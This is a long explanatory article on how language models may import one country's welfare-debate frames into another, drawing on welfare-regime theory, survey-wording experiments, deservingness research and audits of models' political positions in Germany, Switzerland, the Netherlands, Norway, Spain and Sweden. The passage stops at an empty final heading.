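# How language models frame redistribution and welfare debates across national contexts

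## How welfare debates differ between countries, and what a frame is

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people in many countries ask them about taxes, benefits, pensions and inequality. Those countries run different programmes, call them by different names and argue about different issues. A view of child benefit that counts as moderate in Sweden would put an American politician well to the left. A country's *policy tradition* on such a question is its institutions, vocabulary and range of respectable positions.

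An assistant can get a policy tradition wrong without stating anything false. A Dane who asks whether unemployment benefit is too generous might receive an accurate answer about "big government" that has little to do with what Danish parties argue about. This is *framing import*, which means presenting one country's policy question through the institutions, vocabulary or opposing sides of another. Few researchers have measured it directly in language models, so the best guide to what an imported frame would look like is several decades of surveys and experiments on how people think about welfare.

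### Programmes and regimes

*Redistribution* means changing the distribution of income or wealth through taxes, cash benefits and public services. The Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States, for example, tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, most of them parents, and pays them cash when the credit exceeds the tax they owe. Economists often measure redistribution with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In *Whose preferences matter for redistribution*, Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2024) calculated the percentage by which taxes and transfers reduced each country's Gini. A fall from 0.50 to 0.30, for instance, is a reduction of 40 per cent.

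Germany's statutory pension is *social insurance*, a benefit that people earn through contributions. Workers and their employers pay in, and the pension depends on how long they paid in and on the worker's earnings. Britain's Universal Credit is, despite its name, a *means-tested benefit*, which goes only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit. The payment shrinks as earnings rise, and a claimant with more than £16,000 in savings normally gets nothing. Sweden's child allowance is a *universal benefit*. Every parent of a child under sixteen receives the same basic amount, regardless of income.

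All countries mix these instruments, but in different proportions, and the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen used those differences to sort countries into three types. His book *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990) compared eighteen rich democracies on how far people could live decently without paid work and what kind of social order the benefits produced. In the *liberal* regime, clearest in the United States, the state mostly helps people who can show need and leaves the rest to the market. The *conservative* or corporatist regime of Germany and Austria ties benefits to contributions, which preserves occupational and status differences. The *social-democratic* regime of Scandinavia gives all residents generous benefits and services as a right.

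The main objection to the typology is that it grew out of north-western Europe and the English-speaking countries and fits much of the world badly. The political scientist Maurizio Ferrera argued in 1996 that Southern Europe had its own model, which combined generous pensions for workers in protected jobs, national health services open to all, and very little for people who had neither work nor family to rely on. Ian Holliday made a similar case for East Asia in 2000, arguing that governments there subordinated social policy to economic growth and spent on schooling and health before income support. In Latin America, a country can have a contributory system that resembles Germany's in law while much of the workforce is informal and never pays into it, so the political question is often whether to reach those people with tax-financed transfers. A test of language models that samples one country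 from each of Esping-Andersen's regimes would therefore miss several welfare traditions in places where assistants have many users.

Public opinion also varies by country. The World Values Survey asks respondents to place themselves between two statements, one saying that incomes should be more equal and the other that larger income differences are needed as incentives for effort. Using nearly 238,000 answers from 93 countries, Maréchal and colleagues found that people of lower status wanted more equality than people of higher status in most countries. But in countries where the lowest 5 per cent by status wanted more equality, the highest 5 per cent tended to want more too (a correlation of 0.54), and the correlation between the lowest group and the middle was 0.78. Countries whose citizens wanted more equality also tended to redistribute more (a correlation of 0.42). What counts as a moderate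 view therefore differs between countries. The survey question is also not entirely neutral, because it sets equality against incentives, and someone who thinks that a good safety net makes people more willing to take risks has no natural place on the scale.

### What "welfare" refers to

In American usage, "welfare" usually means narrow, means-tested aid to the poor, especially cash assistance from Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. Scholars also use the word this way. Ali, Beramendi and colleagues (2026), for example, gloss "means-tested transfer programs" as "welfare" in *Race, redistribution, and partisanship*. This meaning is fairly recent. Tom Smith, who directed surveys at the University of Chicago, checked nine dictionaries for his 1987 article, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*. He found that the sense of organised activity for the disadvantaged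 dates from 1904, and that none of them listed the sense of relief payments before the mid-1960s.

"Welfare state", by contrast, means the whole system in most countries, with pensions and health care as its largest parts. In Swedish politics, the word *välfärden* commonly means schools, hospitals and care for the elderly. If a Swede asks an assistant whether *välfärden* gets too little money, the question is about nurses and teachers, and an answer about cash for people out of work would not address it. British usage is in between. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 dealt with working-age benefits and created Universal Credit, so "welfare" in its title is close to the American sense, but Britain's official budget forecaster counts the state pension as welfare spending.

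The difference matters because the word "welfare" implies a good deal of argument, and the concept of a frame is a way to describe that argument.

### Frames, and the experiments on one word

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote his 1993 article *Framing* (republished in 2015) to clarify a term that many disciplines used loosely. He defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them prominent in a text, so that the text promotes some combination of a problem definition, a causal explanation, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

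A rise in the number of people claiming unemployment benefit can be framed in different ways. In one frame, the problem is dependency, the cause is generous payments, the moral point is unfairness to taxpayers and the remedy is tighter conditions. In another, the problem is lost income, the cause is a collapse in demand, the moral point is society's obligation to the unlucky and the remedy is higher benefits. The same statistics can appear in both. Entman added that a single sentence may cover several of these elements and that a frame need not contain all four, so a coder who requires all four will miss many frames.

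Two other points in Entman's article apply closely to language models. What a text omits may matter as much as what it includes, because readers cannot weigh an alternative they never see. And journalists may follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, if the facts on the other side are too scattered to form a rival interpretation. The same complaint could be made about an assistant that ends each answer with a sentence beginning "critics argue". Entman also located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture, and he described culture as the stock of frames that people in a group commonly invoke. A policy tradition includes such a stock. Finding a frame in a text does not show that it changed a reader's mind, since readers bring their own frames.

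The best-known evidence that a single word can act as a frame comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. In 1984, as Smith (2006) describes, the survey began giving different wordings of the list to randomly chosen groups of respondents, so any difference in the answers must come from the wording. One group heard "welfare" and another heard "assistance to the poor". Smith reported that in 1985, 64.7 per cent said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while 19.3 per cent said so of welfare. The average gap across this and other surveys going back to 1968 was 39 percentage points.

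The gap has lasted. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, give the following percentages for "too little".

| Year | Welfare | Assistance to the poor | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.4 | 63.2 | 53.9 |
| 1994 | 13.1 | 59.3 | 49.1 |
| 2008 | 25.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| 2018 | 23.6 | 73.2 | 60.5 |

The last column covers the American public pension, which is social insurance and, by any European definition, a central part of the welfare state. Americans like this pension, and most of them dislike only a much smaller part of the welfare state. Someone who read only the "welfare" column would wrongly conclude that they reject the welfare state as a whole.

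It is less certain why the word has this effect. One explanation, which Albrekt Larsen (2011) summarises from the political scientist Martin Gilens, is a specific stereotype of Black Americans as lazy, rooted in the defence of slavery, more than any general dislike. Ali and colleagues likewise report a strong association between white Americans' views of Black recipients and their support for means-tested programmes. Race may well explain the level of support, but it does not explain the gap between the two wordings. Smith compared both items with twenty questions on race and found that racial attitudes predicted answers to "assistance to the poor" about as well as answers to "welfare". He thought it more likely that "welfare" also calls up waste, fraud and bureaucracy. His data had no direct question on waste, so he inferred this, partly from the finding that people who thought their taxes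 too high were more likely to oppose spending on welfare but not on the poor.

In a more recent experiment, the choice of word made no significant difference. YouGov's *Majorities of Republicans say immigrants and refugees receive too much government welfare* reports a June 2024 survey that asked 1,105 American adults about either "government welfare" or "government assistance". The sample was much smaller than those of the General Social Survey, but a gap of 40 or 50 points would have been hard to miss. However, YouGov's questions differed in naming 25 groups, including veterans, elderly people and refugees, and in listing benefits that included health care and education. Respondents who already know that the money goes to veterans have little need to infer the recipient from the word "welfare". If that reading is right, the word matters most when nothing else in the question identifies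 the claimant, which is often the case in short questions to an assistant.

### Who deserves help

People judge welfare claimants on fairly regular grounds, which Wim van Oorschot, a Belgium-based sociologist of welfare opinion, and other researchers sort into five *deservingness criteria*. People are more willing to help claimants who had little *control* over their misfortune, whose *attitude* is grateful and compliant, who have contributed or will contribute (*reciprocity*), who belong to the same group as the person judging (*identity*), and whose *need* is great. Control has an especially strong influence, and Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that fourteen language models also favoured claimants whose hardship had an outside cause.

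Most of the research behind this list used fixed survey questions, so it could not show whether people use these criteria unprompted. For *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, Van Oorschot, Tijs Laenen and Federica Rossetti therefore analysed four focus groups each in Denmark, Germany and Britain. The participants discussed six imaginary people, including a pensioner, an unemployed person, a well-off worker and an immigrant, and ranked them by their claim to support. Need dominated the British discussions, while reciprocity dominated the German ones. The Danes were torn between need, reciprocity and a principle outside the five, that everyone should get the same.

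These are roughly the criteria that each country's own institutions embody. Causation could run either way, since people may learn norms from the programmes they live under and may also vote for programmes that suit their norms. Christian Albrekt Larsen argues that means-testing itself makes people suspicious of recipients. When a programme separates payers from receivers, people ask whether the receivers deserve it, a question that hardly arises with a universal programme. Twelve focus groups cannot settle that, but they do suggest what an imported frame might look like in practice. For example, an assistant that discusses a German pension reform only in terms of which pensioners are poorest has applied the criterion that came first in Britain to a system that Germans largely defend because people paid into it.

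The criteria are hard to identify mechanically in a text. The same study points out that one person may take a claimant's extra earnings as a sign of less need, another may see them as cheating, and a third may be pleased that the claimant works at all.

### Luck, effort and the claimant nobody described

The criterion of control rests on a belief about how people become rich or poor, and Americans and Europeans are well known to differ on this. Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, in *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004), used World Values Survey answers from the 1980s and 1990s. Sixty per cent of Americans said that the poor were lazy, compared with 26 per cent of Europeans. Only 29 per cent of Americans thought the poor were trapped in poverty, compared with 60 per cent of Europeans, and 30 per cent of Americans thought that luck determined income, compared with 54 per cent of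 Europeans.

Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos showed in *Fairness and Redistribution* (2005) how two societies with the same sense of fairness could come to hold different beliefs about what determines income, and both be right. If people expect effort to determine income, they vote for low taxes, which encourage effort. Effort then accounts for more of the differences in income, which confirms the belief. People who expect luck and connections to matter more vote for high taxes to correct the result. Those taxes reduce the return to effort, so luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences, and this belief is confirmed too. In this model, neither tradition rests on a mistake that an assistant could correct.

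A small piece of algebra separates the belief from the value. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, consider an observer who divides a prize between the winner and the loser of a contest without having seen how well either performed. Let *f* be the share that the observer thinks fair for the weaker performer, and let *π* be the probability that the winner really was the better one. The best the observer can do is to move to the loser a share

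*r* = *πf* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*).

If the winner was certainly better, *π* is 1 and the loser gets *f*. If a coin toss decided the outcome, *π* is one half and the loser gets half, whatever the observer thinks about merit. Suppose two people agree that the weaker performer should have a fifth. One believes that the better competitor wins nine times in ten and transfers 26 per cent to the loser; the other believes it is six times in ten and transfers 44 per cent. They share a principle and disagree only about how often the better competitor wins, though in a political argument it would be easy to think they disagreed on principle.

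The same researchers then ran the contest with 2,400 workers and 1,170 American observers. The observers moved 27.6 per cent of the earnings to the loser when luck took the form of a coin flip, and 23.3 per cent when it took the form of a head start, a multiplier on one worker's output. They underestimated how much a small head start matters, and the difference shrank when the experimenters told them the actual probabilities. Explaining inequality as the result of chance may therefore lead the same reader to a somewhat different conclusion than explaining it as the result of unequal opportunity.

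For *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, Aarøe and Petersen (2014) asked about 1,000 people in Denmark and 1,000 in the United States whether to tighten the eligibility rules for a man on social welfare. Among respondents who learned nothing more about him, Americans were more sceptical than Danes. Others read either that he had always worked, had lost his job after an injury and was keen to find another, or that he was clearly lazy. In both of those groups, Danes and Americans were statistically indistinguishable. The national difference lay in what people assumed about the man when they had no information, which suggests a difference in beliefs more than in values.

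This result probably does not explain the whole difference. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden had Americans and Norwegians divide money in identical situations. The two groups still differed in what they considered fair, though not in how much they cared about efficiency. In the formula, *f* varies between countries, as *π* does. Americans also do not share a single belief that could be imported. When YouGov asked what explains financial success, 46 per cent of Americans said personal qualities and outside conditions equally; 44 per cent of Republicans gave most or all of the credit to personal qualities, against 11 per cent of Democrats. That 33-point difference is about as large as the one Alesina and Glaeser found between America and Europe on whether the poor are lazy.

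The Danish-American experiment is the most suggestive of these studies for language models, although it didn't test any. Users rarely describe the claimant, so a model that writes about "people on benefits" has to fill in what they are like, and it may draw on an American image of them.

### Three levels of framing import

Suppose a user in Sweden asks whether the country should cut the child allowance. The answer could go wrong at three levels.

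The first error is describing the wrong institutions. The assistant tells the user that families above a certain income do not qualify, but Sweden's allowance has no income limit. Anyone with access to the rules can check this. The error often comes from the *jurisdictional default*, the country whose rules a model applies when the user names none, but a model may also identify the right country and get the programme's rules wrong.

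The second is foreign vocabulary. The answer gets the facts right but calls the allowance an "entitlement" or a "welfare programme", American terms that connote waste and idleness. To detect this, a reader has to know how Swedes of different parties talk. Translation makes it harder to detect, because a literal Swedish version of an American term may be a correct Swedish word that nobody uses in this debate.

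The third level consists of opposing sides or reasons taken from another country's debate. In the United States, a dispute over benefits quickly becomes a dispute over the size of government. In April 2024, 74 per cent of registered voters who supported Joe Biden wanted a bigger government with more services, and 80 per cent thought that aid to the poor did more good than harm (Pew Research Center, 2024). Donald Trump's supporters took the opposite view by similar margins. An assistant could describe both camps fairly and still give the Swedish user very little help. One argument with a long history in Scandinavia is that paying rich parents too keeps the middle class loyal to the system, so a universal benefit may eventually do more for the poor than one aimed at them. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme gave the classic statement of this argument in 1998 and called it the paradox of redistribution.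 It is a reason to pay people who do not need the money, and it does not fit on a scale from big government to small.

A model may get every rule right and still import the sides of the debate from another country, which is the hardest case to notice because nothing in the answer is untrue. A study that catches assistants citing the wrong country's law shows the first kind of import but not the third. Studies that place a model to the left or right of centre don't show the third kind either, since a model could lean left and still describe a Swedish debate in terms of Sweden's own sides.

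Calling language models' suspected default "Anglo-American" can hide differences between British and American welfare debates, even though Esping-Andersen's liberal regime seems to justify the term. In health care, for example, Britain's National Health Service covers residents out of general taxation and charges for few services at the point of use, and the main parties have long competed over who will look after it better. The United States has a public programme for people over 65 (Medicare), a means-tested one for people on low incomes (Medicaid), and employer insurance for most of the rest. In an AP-NORC poll that PBS reported in *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much*, very few adults in either party thought that the country spent too much on Social Security or Medicare, but the parties were further apart on Medicaid and assistance to the poor. The term "social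 security" also has different meanings, as it refers to cash benefits in general in Britain and to one federal programme in the United States. A researcher who suspects an Anglo-American default should score American and British content separately, and may find only one of the two defaults.

### Where a default frame could come from

A model is trained in stages, and an imported frame could enter at any of them. In *pretraining*, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. English has had the largest share of this text. It made up about 93 per cent of the words in the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, though developers have since added much more text in other languages. If most of the sentences around the word "welfare" came from American writers, the model will be most likely to follow the word with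 American associations. Pretraining could also leave gaps, since a small country's debates may make up very little of the text.

*Post-training* turns this predictor into an assistant. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A frame may enter at this stage through assumptions about what counts as balanced. If the instruction is to present both sides of a political question, without specifying which sides, a rater in California may reward the two that sound familiar. Post-training could also reduce the problem if the developer taught the model to work out the user's country first.

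The *system prompt* is text that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before the user's first message. It may give the date, set a tone or name a country. It changes the answers without changing the model, so one model may frame the same question differently in two products. This also makes it useful for research. If adding one line saying that the user lives in Sweden brings out the Swedish arguments, the model could already produce them but used others by default. The cause is probably in training if the answer still presents the American camps after that line is added.

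## Where models stand against each country's parties and publics

Most research on the politics of language models measures their opinions rather than how they frame issues. In these studies, called *audits*, researchers ask a model a fixed set of political questions and compare its answers with the recorded positions of parties, legislators or the public. An audit can place a model on one side of a country's argument about pensions or taxes, but it seldom reveals whether the model frames that argument in terms imported from another country.

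Many audits also produce a single left-right score that combines benefits with migration, climate and crime. A model's answers can favor generous benefits and strict crime policy, so the score may not reflect what the model writes about welfare. Few researchers publish a separate welfare result. Miyazaki and Hall, who ran an experiment during Japan's 2026 Lower House election, call the literature overwhelmingly US-centric, and most audits that use other countries' parties come from Europe.

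### Voting advice questionnaires

A *voting advice application* is a public questionnaire that matches a voter's answers with parties' stated positions. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote are the best-known examples, and millions of people use them before elections. They are useful to researchers because local editors choose the statements and the parties' answers are on record.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, took 239 statements from questionnaires in seven European countries, such as a Polish one on raising taxes for top earners and an Italian one on putting health care entirely in the hands of the state. To separate stable preferences from accidents of wording, they gave six models each statement in its original form, paraphrased, negated and with its meaning reversed. They also varied the instructions and the order of the answer options,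 and sampled 30 responses to each prompt. For each model, they then kept only the statements it answered consistently. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under all six sets of instructions for 83 per cent of the statements, compared with only 36 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model.

Ceron and colleagues found that the larger models agreed most with left-leaning parties overall. The medium-sized and large models strongly favoured expanding the welfare state, but they also gave moderate support to liberal economic policy and to restraint in public finances. Most of them favoured tough law-and-order measures, and they had no clear position on migration. Higher welfare spending is hard to combine with tighter budgets, but the questionnaire takes each statement separately, so a model can agree with both. The models are old, and the study used English translations throughout and sorted the statements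 into categories drawn from Swiss politics. Its results show a general preference for welfare spending, but not whether the models treated a Polish benefit differently from a Dutch one.

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 German election. They tested seven models that anyone can download, in German and in English. If yes is 0, neutral is 1 and no is 2, a model's agreement with a party is the average over all statements of

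1 − |*a* − *b*| / 2,

where *a* is the party's answer and *b* is the model's. With the German statements, average agreement was 68 per cent for the Left, 67 per cent each for the Greens and the Social Democrats, 47 per cent for the Christian Democrats and 39 per cent for the far-right AfD. The lean to the left grew with the size of the model.

The formula gives half a point for every neutral answer, so a model that is neutral on everything scores at least 50 per cent with every party. In English, the small model Mistral 7B took a side on only three statements, and its agreement with the twelve parties ranged from 51 to 59 per cent. The researchers' summary score follows the seating order of the Bundestag, which puts the Greens in the exact middle, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist.

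About a quarter of the statements concerned taxes, benefits, pensions or pay. One proposed withdrawing the citizen's allowance (*Bürgergeld*), then Germany's means-tested benefit for people able to work, from those who repeatedly refuse job offers. Others proposed retirement without deductions after 40 years of contributions, a higher top rate of income tax and a minimum wage of €15. Exler and colleagues chart every answer but calculate agreement only across all 38 statements, so a model's high score with the Left party could come mostly from its answers on climate and asylum. The citizen's allowance item also separates left from right less clearly than it appears to, because in 2024 a government led by the Social Democrats allowed job centres to stop the standard payment for up to two months when a claimant wilfully refused work.

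Swiss data come closer to a separate result for welfare. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave the Smartvote questionnaire to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house. The models were significantly to the left of the parliamentary average in nine of thirteen policy areas. The exceptions were democracy and media, security, foreign policy, and ethics, so social policy and taxation were presumably among the nine. But Barmettler had to drop eight questions that asked respondents to divide up a budget, where a supporter of higher benefits has to say what should get less, because their format did not fit the statistical method.

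### Votes in parliament

Parliamentary records show how each party voted on thousands of motions, whereas questionnaires contain only a few dozen selected statements. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instructed models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain, as members of the Spanish Congress can.

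To place parties and models on one map, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate Europe's parties. One axis covers economics, including redistribution and the role of the state, and the other runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the parties' ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they tested the method by leaving out one party at a time, it explained between 81 and 97 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings.

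Scoring economics and culture separately, rather than on a single left-right scale, matters in the Netherlands. The models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, which runs from 0 to 10, and Chen and colleagues place them with the centre-left. On the cultural axis they scored about 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats and far from the progressive parties at 1 to 2. The paper's general description of the models as culturally liberal-progressive therefore fits the Dutch results poorly. In Norway the models were nearer to the core of the left. In Spain they were somewhat further right on economics, closest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties.

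The economic coordinate estimates where experts would put a party that voted like the model. It doesn't measure views on welfare alone, because the regression uses every motion, including those on farming and asylum. A position in the middle of the map is also ambiguous, because a model that voted more or less at random would probably end up there. Some of the models may have voted this way, since most were small and several generations behind those that people now use, and the smaller ones sometimes changed their vote when the researchers reworded the instruction.

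The lean was clearer on the simpler measure, the share of motions on which a model voted with each party. In all three countries, models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. GPT-4o mini was also less willing to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, even when the rest of the text was identical.

### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

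People often ask an assistant to write an essay, a speech or a post, but rarely ask it to vote. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built 2.49 million English prompts for such writing from real users' requests. They found that ten models were very similar to one another and that, on a subset of issues, all were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

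In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 propositions from three Swedish voting advice applications, added ten of their own and combined each with 77 writing tasks. They wrote each combination in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 Swedish texts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as the *judge model*, grading each text on a scale from entirely in favour of the proposition to entirely against it. The researchers prepared a sample of 540 texts so that human coders could check the grades, but released the paper before that check was finished.

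They then measured the distance between each model's average position and each party's, with positions ranging from −2 (complete disagreement) to +2 (complete agreement).

| Party, from left to right | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
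| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral were within 0.04 of Claude for every party. The Social Democrats were nominally the closest party for all six models, but after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology described models as ending up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape".

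GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party may mean only that those parties seldom chose the strongest answer. Parties could answer only −2, −1, 1 or 2, while GPT wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would have a position of 0 throughout, and its distance from each party would be the average strength of that party's answers, between 1 and 2. Every distance in the study is in that range, whereas a model that shared a centrist party's views would have a distance near zero.

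The neutral prompts were also somewhat leading. The researchers' English example is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites agreement. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue in response to neutral prompts, and the issues included both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax".

Grok differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. Its texts leaned towards requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (1.22, against an average of −0.03 for the others), and it was more favourable to prison sentences for children (1.40 against 0.63). It opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported. These differences do not show that Grok was further right on redistribution.

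The questionnaire included a wealth tax, a higher child allowance, a cap on total benefits, stricter unemployment insurance and a time limit on sickness insurance, but Bruinsma and colleagues did not calculate a position for these items as a group. The only welfare result they discuss is on whether immigrants should meet certain requirements before gaining access to Swedish welfare. Grok scored 1.57 and the other models averaged 0.71, so all the models leaned the same way and Grok leaned further.

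### One stance in two countries

Comparable models looked Democratic in the United States but unaligned in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that this apparent conflict reflects differences between the countries more than between the models, because Swedish politics as a whole is further to the left on taxes and social services.

For example, a model that consistently favoured paying parents the same monthly sum for each child, whether or not they work, would be centrist in Sweden and left of centre in the United States. Sweden's child allowance, which dates from 1948, already works this way, and governments of both blocs have kept it. The proposition in the Swedish questionnaires concerns only whether the allowance should be higher. In the United States, Congress came close to such a policy in 2021, when it extended the full child tax credit to parents without earnings and paid part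 of it monthly. No Republican in either chamber voted for the law, and the expansion lapsed at the end of the year.

A model that looks moderate in Sweden may have adapted to Swedish politics, or it may express the same opinions everywhere and those opinions happen to be ordinary among Swedish parties. Comparing the two studies cannot show which explanation is right, because they also used different issues and languages, and one compared models with voters while the other compared them with parties. A cleaner test would give one model a single list of benefit proposals and compare the same set of answers with the positions of parties in several countries.

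### National surveys

Parties are an imperfect guide to what a population thinks, so other researchers compare models with opinion polls. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA in 2023 from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. By default, their model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some other Western countries. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study as finding that telling the model to answer as someone of a given nationality moved its answers towards that country much more than translating the question did.

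Tao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). They placed several GPT models on a well-known map of national values, where the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The map is based on ten survey measures, which cover matters such as religion, trust, national pride and abortion but not taxes or benefits. The results therefore don't show that models hold American views on redistribution, particularly as the United States and Sweden, both rich Western countries, differ so much on that subject.

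Pistilli and colleagues gathered 699 statements in five languages from governments, civil rights groups, news agencies and other national sources, more than 200 of them on social welfare. Germany supplied the most, and others came from Australia, Turkey, Italy, France and Singapore. Native or near-native speakers chose statements in the original languages, which preserves vocabulary that a translated American survey would lose. The models differed most from one another on social welfare, immigration and LGBTQI rights, so a user's choice of assistant may matter more for questions about benefits than for some other topics.

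The study did not compare the models with public opinion in any of these countries, so it cannot show which model was closest to German or Turkish views. The researchers also introduced their own frame by labelling each welfare statement with values taken from human rights documents, such as the rights to housing and health. These labels suit a tradition in which residents have social rights better than they suit Singapore, whose governments have long put self-reliance and family support first.

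In a more recent paper, *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether a model's answers differ between countries as much as people's do. They asked GPT-4o mini how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that survey teams had used in each country. They then compared its answers with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The gap between Western countries and the rest was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, but differences within each of the two groups were about the same or slightly larger.

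Two of the items, claiming government benefits without being entitled to them and cheating on taxes, touch on the welfare state. The model almost always condemned both, with hardly any variation between countries, while real populations were more lenient and varied more. Since a person can want generous benefits and still condemn fraud, this is evidence about attitudes to honesty and does not show that the model has a uniform view of how generous benefits should be. The World Values Survey's question on income equality, which Maréchal and colleagues used, would be a more direct test, but Vicario and colleagues did not include it.

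### The dispute over forced choices

Most of these comparisons depend on making a model choose between fixed answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) challenged that practice by studying the Political Compass Test, a 62-proposition online quiz used in many earlier audits. Models gave different answers when the researchers stopped forcing them to choose, forced them in a different way, reworded the propositions, or let them write freely.

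A forced choice removes qualifications. A model that would write three paragraphs for a benefit cap and three against must still pick a side, and small features of the prompt may determine which. If a model agrees with both a proposal and its opposite, it has no stance to measure. Ceron and colleagues found that their largest model was as consistent as human respondents when they paraphrased a statement, but much less consistent than humans when they negated one.

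Even a clear yes or no may not reflect a position on the policy itself. Pistilli and colleagues asked models whether it was true that accessibility is "a quality standard for a modern country". One model answered that the statement was false because modernity also depends on many other things. If only the true-or-false answer were recorded, it would count as opposition to access for disabled people.

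In free writing, a model mostly writes what the user wants. In Sweden, when the prompt called a proposal a good idea, between 83 and 93 per cent of the texts supported it, depending on the model. When the prompt called it a bad idea, at least 97 per cent opposed it. A model's default stance therefore matters mainly for users who do not reveal a preference, and a regular user's earlier conversations may reveal one. Chalmers University of Technology notes that the researchers tested the models without earlier conversations.

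The format is only part of the dispute, as Barmettler showed by giving models two tests that both forced a choice, the Smartvote questionnaire and a yes-or-no vote on 48 Swiss referendums based on their official summaries. On Smartvote, the eight usable flagship models tended to agree most with the left and least with the right, but on the referendums their agreement was highest with the centre parties. From Smartvote to the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and agreement with the centre-right FDP by only 6, although part of the drop came from replacing a four-point scale with a two-point one. A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right in the referendums.

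His preferred explanation is that a questionnaire states a principle, while a referendum proposes a specific law with costs. In 2024 the Swiss voted on adding a thirteenth monthly payment to the public pension, at a cost of more than 4 billion francs a year. Someone may favour better pensions and still vote against that proposal. Left-wing parties also recommend change more often, so a model that tends to vote against change will look less left-wing whatever its position on redistribution. Grok and Mistral fit this description closely. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones.

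The models may instead have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98 per cent of the time. Barmettler replies that memory could not produce the shift to the centre, because knowing the outcome does not determine which party's advice a vote will match. This argument seems weak, because centre parties win Swiss referendums more often than parties at either end, so a model that had memorised the results would look centrist too. Agreement with the results was not significantly lower for votes held after a model's release, which is better evidence against memorisation, but no model had more than eight such votes.

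In the parliamentary study, Chen and colleagues also used real proposals but still found a lean to the left. The two results may be compatible. A motion typically asks the government to do something and need not say what it will cost, which makes it more like a questionnaire item than a Swiss bill. Chen and colleagues also tested older and smaller models. If Barmettler is right about costs, stating the cost of each Dutch motion should move models towards the centre, but nobody seems to have tried this.

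A finding by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), cited by Barmettler, gives some support to questionnaires. The choice of model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in answers, and the phrasing explained less than 2 per cent. Questionnaires may thus rank models well against each other but still be unreliable about where any of them stands. A model's position matters more than its rank to a user who wants to know how an assistant will treat a pension reform.

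### What a stance score leaves out

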